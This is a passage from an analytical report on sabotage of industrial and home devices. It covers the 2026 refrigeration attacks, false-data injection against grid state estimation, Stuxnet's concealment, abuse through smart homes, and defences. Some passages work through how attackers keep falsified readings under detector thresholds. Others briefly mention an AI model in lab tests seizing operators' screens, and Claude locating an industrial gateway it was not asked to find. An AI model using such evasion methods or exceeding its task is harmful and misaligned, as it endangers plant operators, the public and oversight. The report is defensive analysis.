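- The attackers used the same servers and other infrastructure to scout industrial equipment, with techniques that the unit had used since at least April.
- They searched for refrigeration controllers with a scanning tool that the unit commonly uses.
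- A propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack from 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure.

The shared infrastructure is probably the strongest of these. Another group could use the same scanning tool or leave Farsi behind to mislead investigators, and a propaganda outlet might publicise somebody else's attack. The agencies may have secret intelligence, but the published evidence is circumstantial, and CERT-FR describes it as a body of indications. Paris prosecutors are seeking arrest warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies. No court has yet tested the evidence, and Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

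The French report does not cover the November wave. By mid-November, no government had publicly said who carried it out or whether the same people were behind both attacks. The method was similar, but the October attack had by then been in the news for three weeks, so others could have copied it. Groups linked to Russia had also claimed more than 20 attacks on refrigeration systems since January, according to Cybernews.

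If the French attribution is correct, the incident weakens the sceptics' argument about motive and deterrence, since a state unit apparently caused deliberate damage in a country it was not at war with. But the harm was much smaller than a national blackout would cause, and deterrence should be stronger against an attack on that scale. France also responded by summoning the Iranian ambassador and seeking sanctions.

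### Iranian attacks on industrial controllers

Shahid Kaveh was already known for attacks on industrial equipment. In late 2023 it compromised Israeli-made PLCs in several US states. The attackers left messages calling Israeli equipment a legitimate target but caused no significant disruption at the time.

The attacks in spring 2026 were more serious. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published on 7 April with four other agencies, warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting internet-connected PLCs, including some made by Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer. Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code*, which reproduces parts of the advisory, dates the activity to March or earlier. The attackers interfered with project files, which hold a controller's program and settings,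 and changed the data on operators' screens.

*Trail of Iran's fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (The National, 2026) reports that the targets included water utilities, energy companies and government facilities. The US agencies blamed a group affiliated with Iran, and the article notes similarities to Shahid Kaveh's earlier work. CERT-FR says the unit claimed a large sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests in March and April, including attacks on refrigeration equipment in Israel. Such a group has reasons to exaggerate, so its claims are weak evidence of how much damage it did.

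Public sources give less detail about the physical effects than in the French case. *Cyber Operations* (2026), a briefing compiled from news reports, mentions operational disruption and financial loss among the victims. Disruption could mean that pumps stopped, or only that staff had to run a plant by hand while they repaired their screens. These attacks are therefore good evidence that outsiders can interfere with working industrial controllers, but weaker evidence of how much harm they can do.

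These attackers altered real operators' screens months before Booz Allen published its laboratory test of AI models, though they were not shown to have used AI. It is unclear whether they could have fooled an operator for long.

The National also reports that Shahid Kaveh shut down an energy site in the UK in July. The British government said the plant was small and its loss posed no risk to the wider energy system. Such a shutdown is a physical effect, but one that an operator notices immediately.

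### What this implies for AI uplift

Nobody has established that AI played a part in the October or November attacks. CERT-FR's account of the October attack does not mention it, and attackers who only had to get past weak passwords would not have needed it. Preminger said after the November wave that AI lets attackers scan networks rapidly for weaknesses, but this remark was about a general trend, not these attacks.

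AI could have helped without leaving a trace on the victims' equipment. CERT-FR reports that since at least June 2024 Shahid Kaveh has had scripts to find, access and control equipment from Schneider Electric, Siemens and Rockwell. Language models that could write code were widely available by then, but the report does not say how the unit wrote its scripts. The 2022 attacks on shops in Russia and Israel are better evidence that people can sabotage refrigeration without AI.

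These cases show that attackers can sabotage hundreds of sites in one night, and there is no evidence that they needed AI to do it. AI probably adds little to attacks this simple, because weak passwords already let the attackers in. A unit that had its own scripts for Siemens equipment in 2024 also had less to gain from AI-written scripts like those US agencies described in August 2026.

AI might matter more once owners have fixed the easy problems. After the October attack, the security company Finite State tested an AI-driven tool on a vulnerable version of Danfoss's software. The researchers gave the tool only the compiled program, without the source code, and did not specify which flaws to look for. Within hours it found two of the three flaws that other researchers had already published. One could let an intruder in without a valid password, and the other could let them run unauthorised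 commands.

This was fast for work that normally requires specialist skill. But Finite State confirmed only the second flaw in a laboratory test. It checked the first by reading the code and did not demonstrate a complete attack from outside. A test on unpublished flaws would be more convincing, because these were already public and the model behind the tool might have learned about them from earlier reports.

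Such a tool could still be important, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chain has 1,000 exposed controllers, of which 300 have weak passwords. An attacker without AI might get into 285 of the 300. Perfect AI help with guessing passwords would add only 15 more. But if AI found a new flaw that worked on all the controllers, the attacker could also reach the 700 that were previously safe.

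AI could also help attackers use the same method on other kinds of equipment. The sabotage in France used an ordinary function that ruins something if it runs at the wrong time. Many appliances and machines probably have such a function, and a language model could search their manuals for candidates, though each would still need testing.

If the attack was as easy as Tellier's remark about the 15-year-old implies, a lack of skill did not prevent it from happening on this scale before. Few people seem to have wanted to do it, which is a reason to doubt that AI will cause a large rise in such attacks. But news of the attacks may have given the idea to people who would never have thought of a freezer as a target, and some of them might need AI to carry it out.

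The refrigeration attacks were widespread but hardly covert, since they stayed hidden for a few hours at most. They also provide little evidence about sabotage of less uniform equipment. The October attackers also attacked hydroelectric plants on the same night but caused only moderate effects. This is weak evidence because nobody knows how hard they tried, but it is what one would expect if damaging a less familiar process takes knowledge that a list of exposed controllers does not provide.

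## Covert manipulation: theory, known cases and detection

The attackers who ruined food in European shops had to stay hidden for only a few hours, because frozen food spoils overnight. But wearing out a pump may take months, and during that time someone might look at a gauge, hear an odd noise or open a cabinet. An attacker can try to hide the change by falsifying the readings, or let people see the damage but lead them to blame something else, such as old age or poor workmanship.

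### False readings that agree with one another

Operators of a power grid can't measure everything they need to know, and their meters are always slightly wrong. So a computer combines readings from many meters with a model of the grid and works out the grid's most likely condition, which engineers call state estimation. The simplest version uses this equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state. H is a table of numbers, based on the grid's layout and equipment, that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is the list of meter errors. The computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those calculated from the estimate. If the overall size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its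 squares) exceeds a threshold, the computer raises an alarm.

This check is good at catching a broken meter, because a broken meter disagrees with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described an attacker who makes the false readings agree. The attacker chooses an error, c, to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then shifts by exactly c, and the new residual is:

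(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, so the check can't tell the difference.

In a small invented example, two identical power lines run side by side, each carrying an unknown x megawatts. Meter 1 measures the first line, meter 2 the second, and meter 3 their total, so H is (1, 1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6. If each meter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW and the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of checks, the threshold is about 6.1 MW. The attacker wants each line to appear to carry 30 MW less than it does.

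| What the attacker alters | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of x | Size of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 101 | 199 | 100 | 1.7 | No |
| Meter 1 only | 71 | 101 | 199 | 95 | 26.3 | Yes |
| Meters 1 and 2 | 71 | 71 | 199 | 90 | 32.9 | Yes |
| All three, by Hc | 71 | 71 | 139 | 70 | 1.7 | No |

If each line can safely carry 110 MW, the operators now think each has 40 MW to spare when it has only 10 MW. The false estimate causes harm only if they act on it, for instance by sending more power down the lines, or if it leads them to miss an existing overload.

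In this example, one unaltered meter is enough to trigger the alarm, but the computer may then identify the wrong meter as faulty. A common way to find the faulty meter is to remove the reading with the largest residual, relative to how much that meter's residual normally varies, and then run the check again. When the attacker has altered meters 1 and 2, this method removes the reading from meter 3, the only unaltered one. The remaining two readings both show 71 MW on each line, so they pass the check. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) analyses such attacks, which succeed even though the computer detects them. An engineer who saw all three readings might well send someone to inspect the meters, but a program that discards bad data automatically would not.

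The attacker can also exploit the errors that the check tolerates. If the attacker controls only meter 1 and lowers its reading by 7 MW, the residual is about 5.5 MW, which does not trigger an alarm, but the estimate falls by only 1.2 MW. In a longer article of the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended their attack to use this tolerance and found in simulations that the extended attack can still introduce errors when the original fails.

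#### What the attacker has to know and control

In the longer article, Liu and colleagues simulated a grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed to control only 10 meters, less than 1% of the total, to put a chosen false value into one part of the estimate. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that an undetectable attack generally requires altering many meters in a coordinated way, though the structure of H sometimes makes a few enough.

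The attacker also needs the current H, which normally only the control centre has. H changes whenever equipment fails or the operator takes it out of service for maintenance, and false readings based on an outdated H will not be quite consistent with one another. The meters are also hard to access because many are in guarded substations, although the attacker could instead alter the data on its way to the control centre.

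Liu and colleagues raise these difficulties themselves. They add that an experienced operator may notice something odd that the software misses, and that their simplified equation becomes inaccurate for large grids. But they also cite later work, based on a more accurate model, in which an attacker manipulates one power-flow reading without triggering an alarm and needs to know less about the grid. All of these results come from calculations and simulations, and people worked out the attacks with ordinary mathematics, without AI.

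### Stuxnet's two attacks

The Stuxnet malware covertly targeted uranium centrifuges at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the operation from the malware's code and from photographs and television footage of the plant, and found two quite different attacks.

A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it at high speed in a fragile rotor. Iran arranged its centrifuges at Natanz in groups of 164, called cascades. The rotors broke so often that Iran's engineers built a protection system to keep each cascade running. The system closed valves around a failing centrifuge and released gas if the pressure rose too high.

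The earlier attack, whose code was uploaded to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, took over this protection system and used it to cause the damage. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators' screens and the plant's alarm software received false data. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The release valves had separate pressure controllers, and Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal.

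The later attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes in all and forced them through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. According to Langner, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program during this attack, so any screen that showed rotor speed would have kept showing the last value. It did not replay recorded readings, as popular accounts often say. The frozen value was good enough because the speed is normally constant. But Langner points out that staff could have heard the change in sound as 164 centrifuges slowed down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

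#### How much damage it did

Langner concludes that the attackers deliberately limited the damage. In the pressure attack, the malware monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before the gas solidified. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause fairly easy for Iranian engineers to find. He believes the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so they would break early, and to convince the engineers that they could not master their own plant. The code supports this inference. The later version still contained the routines that could have disabled the protection system, but the attackers left them switched off.

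The damage Stuxnet did at Natanz is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than the usual rate of breakage, and they thought Stuxnet could have been the reason. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He still estimates that Iran's programme was delayed by two years, but these doubts call for some caution about that figure. The plant's poor reliability helped hide the attack well, and it also prevents outsiders from telling which centrifuges Stuxnet broke and which would have broken anyway. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so it could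 absorb heavy losses.

#### What the concealment cost

Langner argues that the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond completely differently to changes in pressure and speed. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant that they could not have obtained from its computers alone. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. No public accounts exist to check this estimate, but the pressure attack, which was far more carefully concealed, was about ten times as complex as the speed attack.

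The complexity also made the attack fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and either change would have made the pressure attack useless.

The early version of Stuxnet had to reach an engineer's computer through a person, for example on a USB stick, and nobody identified it as malware for six years. The 2009 version could spread by itself through trusted networks and USB sticks, using several previously unknown Windows flaws. It infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. Spreading by itself gave the malware a better chance of reaching its target but made it much easier to notice.

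### Thermostats, locks and lights in abusive relationships

Abusive partners can manipulate a home quietly with far less effort, because they often already have the password. *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018) reported on people who had called helplines and shelters. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off, another found that the code for her front door changed every day, and a third heard the doorbell ring when nobody was there. The callers said they felt as if they were going crazy.

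For *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people in the United States, of whom 17 were advocates who support victims of abuse and three were victims. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. Seven of the 20 reported abusers who used thermostats, lights, televisions or speakers to disturb a home, although the study's list names one of the seven twice. Two described abusers who blocked access to things such as the internet or the house. Spying was much more common, with hidden cameras in 13 accounts and hidden trackers in 14.

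Flickering lights kept one victim awake at night, and changes in temperature raised her energy bill. In most interviews, participants described a case in which the victim was sure that abuse was happening but had no proof from the device. Thermostats and similar products rarely show which user changed a setting, and an abuser who shares the account can delete any record that exists. About half the participants said that victims may not suspect these devices because the devices have been in the home for years and have always worked.

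The sample is small, mostly white women in the Midwest, and most of the accounts are second-hand. It can show how this abuse works but not how common it is. For *Abuse Vectors*, a broader study, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) ran 25,000 Google searches on subjects such as using a camera to spy on a spouse, and collected 70,399 web pages. They examined 320 closely, found 162 relevant, and identified 32 kinds of device that people use, or could use, for abuse. Because the searches were about abuse, the proportion of relevant pages cannot be used to estimate how many homes it affects.

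They sorted the cases into four patterns. An abuser may spy with a hidden device, get into a device without permission, use an ordinary device for a purpose it was not made for, or use a device as its maker intended. Better passwords would help mainly with unauthorised access, because an abuser who is already entitled to change the heating, for example, does not have to break into anything to do so.

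The specialist team at Refuge, a British charity, received 829 referrals for all kinds of technology-related abuse in 2025, up from 512 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. Most of the reports involved watches, rings and similar products, though the charity also mentions locks and heating. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports a 78% rise between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Greater awareness might explain part of the increase, although 42% of British adults in a YouGov poll for Refuge had heard nothing about abusers using technology such as smart devices to control people. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes such abuse as probably under-reported.

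None of these studies attributes the abuse to AI. They are good evidence that someone can repeatedly manipulate an ordinary home without leaving proof, but poor evidence that a stranger could do the same in thousands of homes. A partner knows when the victim is asleep, what will frighten her and which excuses she will believe, and may have installed the devices. He often wants her to notice the effect and doubt her own mind, whereas an attacker who is wearing out a machine would prefer that nobody notice.

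### Checking the readings against physics

The residual check compares meters with one another at a single moment. Physics-based detection also checks whether readings change over time as the physical process requires. If a pump adds water to a tank at a known rate, the level must rise at a matching rate, so a constant reading is suspicious even if its value looks normal.

How much an attacker can do without triggering an alarm depends on how the detector treats small discrepancies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector predicts a tank's water level each minute from the previous reading and the measured flow, and sounds an alarm if the new reading is more than 2 cm from the prediction. The attacker alters the readings so that they fall behind the true level by just under 2 cm more each minute. No single change triggers the alarm, but after an hour the water is almost 120 cm higher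 than the screen shows.

A better detector keeps a running total of the discrepancies, often called a cumulative sum:

S = max(0, S_previous + |r| − b)

Here r is this minute's discrepancy, and b is an allowance for ordinary errors. If b is 0.5 cm and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 5 cm, the attacker can use up the 5 cm once and after that can add only 0.5 cm a minute. The attacker can therefore hide at most 60 × 0.5 + 5 = 35 cm in an hour, and somewhat less in practice because ordinary errors use up part of the allowance.

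If the tank overflows at 1 metre above its normal level, the attacker needs about 50 minutes to cause an overflow when the simple detector is in use, and a little over three hours when the running total is. The running total gives staff more time to notice the problem in some other way, but it does not stop a patient attacker. A smaller b would slow the attacker further, but b has to stay above the average size of the ordinary errors, or those errors would build up in the total and set off the alarm without any attack.

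Detectors of this kind also depend on where their data comes from. At Natanz, the fake readings went to both the screens and the alarm software, so a physics check that relied on the same controller would have received them too. A separate sensor with its own wiring would not have this weakness. Software could also look for signs of a replayed recording, provided that it ran somewhere the attacker did not control. A 21-second loop repeats every tiny fluctuation exactly, and its pressure readings do not respond when someone moves a valve.

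Some harmful changes need no false readings. An attacker could keep a machine at the most demanding end of its permitted range, where its readings would be accurate and pass every check. The small changes in demand that could raise electricity prices also look like ordinary consumption. A detector designed to flag impossible behaviour won't catch either, and someone would have to ask why the machine was always running that way.

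### Where AI might help to hide an attack or find one

In 2013, Langner wrote that Stuxnet revealed a general method for designing attacks on physical processes, and that this method could "ultimately be implemented in algorithms". The attacker looks for a physical weakness in the plant and then for a change to the controls that reliably exploits it. A language model that can read a plant's manuals quickly might help with both steps.

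An attacker who knows H, or the settings of the tank detector, can use a spreadsheet rather than AI to calculate the largest error that will pass. The difficult part is finding out the current value of H or those settings. Software could estimate how a plant's readings depend on one another from a long record of past readings, and AI might help to keep hundreds of false values consistent over weeks. But such a record comes from normal operation and contains little about what happens when a rotor is close to breaking, which is presumably why Stuxnet's makers would have needed a test plant.

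Booz Allen's laboratory tests did not settle whether a model could keep up such a deception, because the model that could have shown operators false information took over their whole screens instead.

Defenders can also use AI systems that learn what normal operation looks like and may detect odd combinations of readings that no engineer wrote a rule for. But if an attacker was already interfering while the system learned, it may treat the interference as normal. It also has the same threshold problem as simpler detectors. A detector that checks once a minute and is wrong 1% of the time will produce about 14 false alarms a day, and tired staff may start to dismiss every alarm. AI could help by sorting the alarms, although an attacker with a copy of the system could practise on it until the attack set off no alarms.

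### Staying hidden, working fast and reaching many sites

A slow attack can do more total damage than a fast one if it lasts long enough. Suppose one attack breaks ten machines a month and has a 50% chance of discovery each month. It will last two months on average and break 20 machines. An attack that breaks only one machine a month but has a 1% monthly chance of discovery will last 100 months on average and break 100 machines. The slow attack suits someone who can wait eight years, such as a state that wants to delay a rival's programme. It is of little use to an extortionist who wants money this month or an army that needs the power off on a particular night.

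Reaching more sites makes it much harder to stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 1% per site per month, and the sites are independent, an attack on one plant has an 89% chance of lasting a year unnoticed. For fifty plants the calculation is:

0.99^(50 × 12) ≈ 0.002

The chance that nobody discovers the manipulation at any of the plants is about 1 in 400. To bring that chance back to 89%, the attacker would have to cut the risk of discovery at each plant to about 0.02% a month, a fiftieth of its original level. AI might lower the risk by fitting the deception to each plant, but a reduction that large would be hard to achieve, especially because part of the risk comes from people who hear a strange noise or take a broken part to a laboratory.

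Real sites are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. Fifty plants that use the same monitoring software may all miss the same trick, but if one plant finds the malware, the others can search for it.

Langner expected most imitators to avoid this problem by giving up on concealment. He argued that attackers could trade some sophistication and reliability for scale by hitting many similar sites at once, and he expected some to want the victim to know about the attack. The refrigeration attacks of 2026 were much closer to this description than to Stuxnet.

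The strong claim about AI requires an attack to be both hidden and widespread, and none of the cases above was both. The pressure attack on Natanz was very well hidden, but its makers built it for one plant's equipment. Abusive partners act in many homes, but each is a separate attacker with a separate victim. AI would have to supply, at every site, the kind of close knowledge that an abusive partner has of one home.

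## Defences and the evidence that they work

To sabotage many sites, an attacker needs access, an understanding of the process, a harmful change to make, a way past interlocks and staff, and a way to repeat the attack. A defence only has to remove one of these. Passwords and firewalls make access harder, hard limits reduce the number of harmful changes an attacker can make, and well-prepared staff can stop an attack already under way.

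Official advice usually recommends such measures without estimating how much each one helps. *Unleashing IoT Security* (Pütz and Miettinen, 2023) cites a finding that up to 91% of recommended practices describe a desired outcome instead of a step a manufacturer can take. The paper proposes turning each practice into a test, running the test on real products and scoring the flaws that the practice would have removed. Pütz and Miettinen found 18 flaws in nine household products. The scores estimate how severe a flaw could be, not how much harm it causes. The tests also left out phone apps and makers' cloud services, where one flaw can affect every customer.

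### Passwords, updates and hard limits

The Mirai botnet spread by trying lists of factory passwords that many devices shared. Giving each device its own password makes devices harder to break into and prevents an attacker who learns one password from using it on the rest. Governments also tell owners to change default passwords and install updates.

van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, tested whether people can follow this advice. They gave 28 people in the Netherlands two cards with official advice, one on passwords and one on updates, and asked them to apply each card to three of six best-selling devices. That made 84 attempts per card.

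| Advice | What the participant reached | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the default password | No password setting | 33 |
| | The password of an online account | 50 |
| | A password on the device | 1 |
| Check for updates | No update information | 27 |
| | The phone app's version only | 19 |
| | The status of the device's own software | 38 |

The researchers had found no shared factory password on any of the six devices, so the password advice did not apply. No participant concluded this, even though the researchers had warned them that some settings might not exist. In 49 of the 50 attempts that ended at an online account, participants mistakenly thought they had done what the card asked. They made the same mistake in all 19 attempts that reached only the phone app's version.

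Ordinary households might do worse, since most participants were highly educated and the researchers had already set up the devices. In six attempts the device updated itself or reported that updates were automatic, and each time the participant finished with no doubt about the result. Six attempts is a small sample, but van Harten and colleagues reasonably conclude that secure defaults are better than advice because they require nothing of the owner.

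They treat the account password as the wrong target, which is correct for a botnet like Mirai. But an attacker who wants to operate a boiler may well target the account, because it can do whatever the owner can. Replacing a weak or reused account password is therefore worthwhile, even if the card was not referring to that password.

Unique passwords would not have protected the DJI vacuums, because the company's servers accepted one customer's credentials for other people's devices. They also do not stop a hijacked assistant, which already has permission to operate the appliances.

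Local control, where commands stay inside the home, makes it harder to repeat an attack across many homes, because an attacker would have to compromise each one separately instead of one manufacturer's cloud. But owners then cannot turn on the heating while they are out unless they set up their own remote connection.

A hard limit works even after an attacker has taken over the account. A maker could, for instance, cap remote temperature settings on a water heater at 120°F (49°C) and require someone to turn a knob on the heater to go higher. The cap has to be in the heater, since an attacker can bypass a limit that exists only in the phone app. Makers can also limit how fast demand rises when many devices are switched on remotely. If each heater waited a random time of up to ten minutes before obeying a remote command to switch on, 600,000 heaters of 5 kW would add about 5 MW of demand a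 second instead of 3,000 MW at once. No field test has measured how many attacks these limits prevent, but the argument for them doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is or whether AI helped.

### Product-security laws in Britain, the EU and the United States

| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Cyber Trust Mark |
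| Status in late 2026 | In force since April 2024 | Reporting duties in force, most others from 11 December 2027 | Voluntary, with no labelled products yet |
| Products | Consumer devices | Most connected products, including industrial ones | Consumer devices |
| Security updates | Makers must publish a minimum period | At least five years, or the product's life if shorter | The label would link to the promised period |

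British government guidance, *Regulations*, lists three main requirements. Makers may not use universal or easily guessable passwords, and they must publish a way to report flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. They can meet the last requirement by announcing a short period. The rules exclude smart meters and electric-car chargers, although chargers are among the appliances that could matter most to a power grid.

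The law's maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, with up to £20,000 a day for a continuing breach, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*. A large maximum fine is weak evidence that the law is enforced. Van Harten and colleagues cite an earlier study of 170 devices whose manuals researchers could obtain, in which only 4.7% of the manuals described a default password. It is hard to credit the law with this low figure, because makers sell the same products in many countries and an international standard had already called for unique or user-chosen passwords.

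The EU's law goes much further. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that makers will have to design products securely, ship them with secure settings and deal with flaws throughout the support period. The law also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs it for a function such as remote control, so it would cover a server flaw like DJI's.

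Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and then a final report. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for a severe incident.

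The French refrigeration attack came one month after these duties began. It lasted about six hours, so a warning within 24 hours could not have saved the food. Fast reports could help potential victims of later attacks, but here the French authorities published their own alert on 12 October, the day the attack came to light. Three weeks later, more than a hundred businesses in other countries still had vulnerable equipment, so a lack of warning was evidently not the only problem.

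Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that makers don't have to report a previously unknown flaw if there is no evidence of malicious use. This is sensible if AI tools are about to find large numbers of flaws, because reporting them all could overwhelm the authorities. It also means that the reports will show which flaws attackers use, but not how many AI has found.

The US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for smart devices, has moved slowly. The government announced it in July 2023, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused it in June 2025 over the lead administrator's links to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026). The FCC chose a new administrator in April 2026. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in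 2027, but that the security requirements and tests are still unsettled. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes a proposal, open for comment until 23 December 2026, that would require makers to renew the label every three years. The label has not yet protected anyone, and even if it succeeds, it will reach only buyers who look for it.

### Equipment that is already installed

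The EU's security requirements apply to products sold from 11 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, older products have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, although the reporting duties already cover them. Industrial equipment often runs for 10 to 15 years. If plants replace controllers at an even rate over 15 years, about two-thirds of the controllers in use in December 2032 will predate the requirements.

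The refrigeration attacks show two ways old equipment stays vulnerable. According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, Danfoss released a fix in August 2026 for flaws that Claroty had found in one of its controllers, but the fix apparently did not cover an older, unsupported version. Attackers also compromised supported controllers whose owners had not installed updates, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*.

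The second point is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets* reports that nobody had linked the supported model to the attack, and Amir Preminger of Claroty did not know which exposed Danfoss systems the attackers had reached. It is also unclear whether the August fix would have helped, because the head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed weak passwords rather than the recently published flaws.

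A factory reset can remove an intruder's changes to a controller, but reconnecting the controller in the same way leaves it open to the same attack. That is why the French authorities advised owners to take compromised controllers off the public internet before returning them to service, according to menow.fr's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés*.

Owners who can't replace an old controller can put it behind a newer gateway, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only authorised users. This is much cheaper than replacing a working refrigeration system, but the gateway becomes a target and needs its own updates. Google counted 90 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, and roughly 20 of them were in security and networking products, going by the figures in the Hindustan Times article.

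### Taking controllers off the internet

The August 2026 advisory on Siemens PLCs contains no special defence against AI. A script needs the same connection and permission to change a controller whether a person or a model wrote it. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell owners to start by listing all their controllers, including any that an outside contractor can reach, because some owners don't know theirs are online.

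In the advisory, the agencies recommend unidirectional gateways, or one-way links, for connections that carry readings to a data historian, a database of past measurements. These gateways let data leave the control network but provide no path back in.

The table compares the main measures with known attacks. Its judgements are based on what investigators have published about each attack, which is sometimes very little.

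| Measure | Known attacks it would probably have stopped | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the internet | The French refrigeration attack, the attacks on US PLCs in spring 2026, and the searches for exposed Siemens PLCs | Stuxnet, which came in through people and USB sticks |
| Strong passwords, with a second login step for remote access | The French attack, if weak passwords were the way in. A password also stopped the Monterrey intruder | A flaw that bypasses the login |
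| Separate the office and control networks | The Monterrey intruder's discovery of the industrial gateway | A controller with its own internet connection |
| Use a one-way link | Any command from Monterrey's office network, even with the right password | A site whose staff need remote control |
| Lock controllers against changes | Siemens scripts that change settings or programs | An intruder who uses an authorised engineer's computer |
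| Install updates | Siemens scripts that depend on known flaws | Weak passwords and unsupported equipment |
| Watch for unusual activity | None at the start, though it might have shortened the attacks on US PLCs | An attack that finishes before anyone responds |

Removing controllers from the internet would have stopped more attacks than any other defence. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports it, since the ICA and Kesko shops affected in November had connected their refrigeration outside their chains' central networks. This pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, because each chain had many other shops. But the comparison was not controlled, and shops on a central network may also have newer equipment and more attentive technicians.

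Preminger also warned, according to Poireault, that installing updates does not make it safe to leave a controller on the internet, and recommended keeping such devices behind a VPN or a private mobile connection. This is less convenient, because technicians need extra steps to fix a freezer remotely. The legal duty to record temperatures is easier to meet, since it only requires data to leave the shop. A one-way link would allow that, but the technician would have to visit to change a setting.

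Network separation weakens over the years as staff and contractors add connections, often for good reasons, and nobody remembers all of them. AI could make this worse. In Monterrey, Claude identified the industrial gateway without being asked to look for one. A utility could use a similar tool to find its own forgotten connections first, provided the tool could only look and not send commands.

### Independent interlocks and manual operation

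An independent interlock limits the damage even if an attacker has completely taken over the ordinary controller. At an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the cold room reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, the manager told Le Monde, according to ITPro. The sprinklers did not depend on the refrigeration controller, so the attackers' changes did not disable them. But they were there to prevent fires, so they could not save the food, and they flooded the stock room.

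A cheap separate thermostat that cut power to the defrost heaters at, say, 15°C would have been more useful, as would an alarm with its own sensor and phone line. The manager thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m., and nobody noticed until a delivery driver arrived at 4 a.m. Five hours might have been enough for someone to switch off the heaters and move some of the stock.

The interlock has to be separate from the process controls in practice, not just on the system diagram. The Siemens PLCs in the advisory include models for safety functions, and NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say an intrusion could result in manipulation of safety interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. If one PLC runs both the process and the interlock, an attacker may be able to change both, whereas a mechanical float switch in a water tank has no software to change.

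Manual operation lets people keep a service running without the compromised equipment, as the French blood service did when its staff moved blood to refrigerators with no network connection. After the attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015, crews restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. This worked because the crews knew how to do it and the substations still had manual controls. A utility whose pumps have been automated for 20 years may have neither the manual controls nor staff who know how to use them.

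Drills would show whether staff can still do this, and whether the backup copies of the controllers' programs work when restored. The effect of drills is hard to measure because successful recovery depends on many other things. The French experience suggests that recovery deserves more attention than it gets. Technicians had to inspect and restore refrigeration systems one site at a time, so an attack that damages 700 sites in six hours can create months of work.

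### Safeguards at AI companies

AI companies can train models to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for misuse, and offer their most capable hacking models only to vetted customers. These safeguards aim to limit what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, so they would have made no difference to the French attack if the attackers used no AI, which seems possible.

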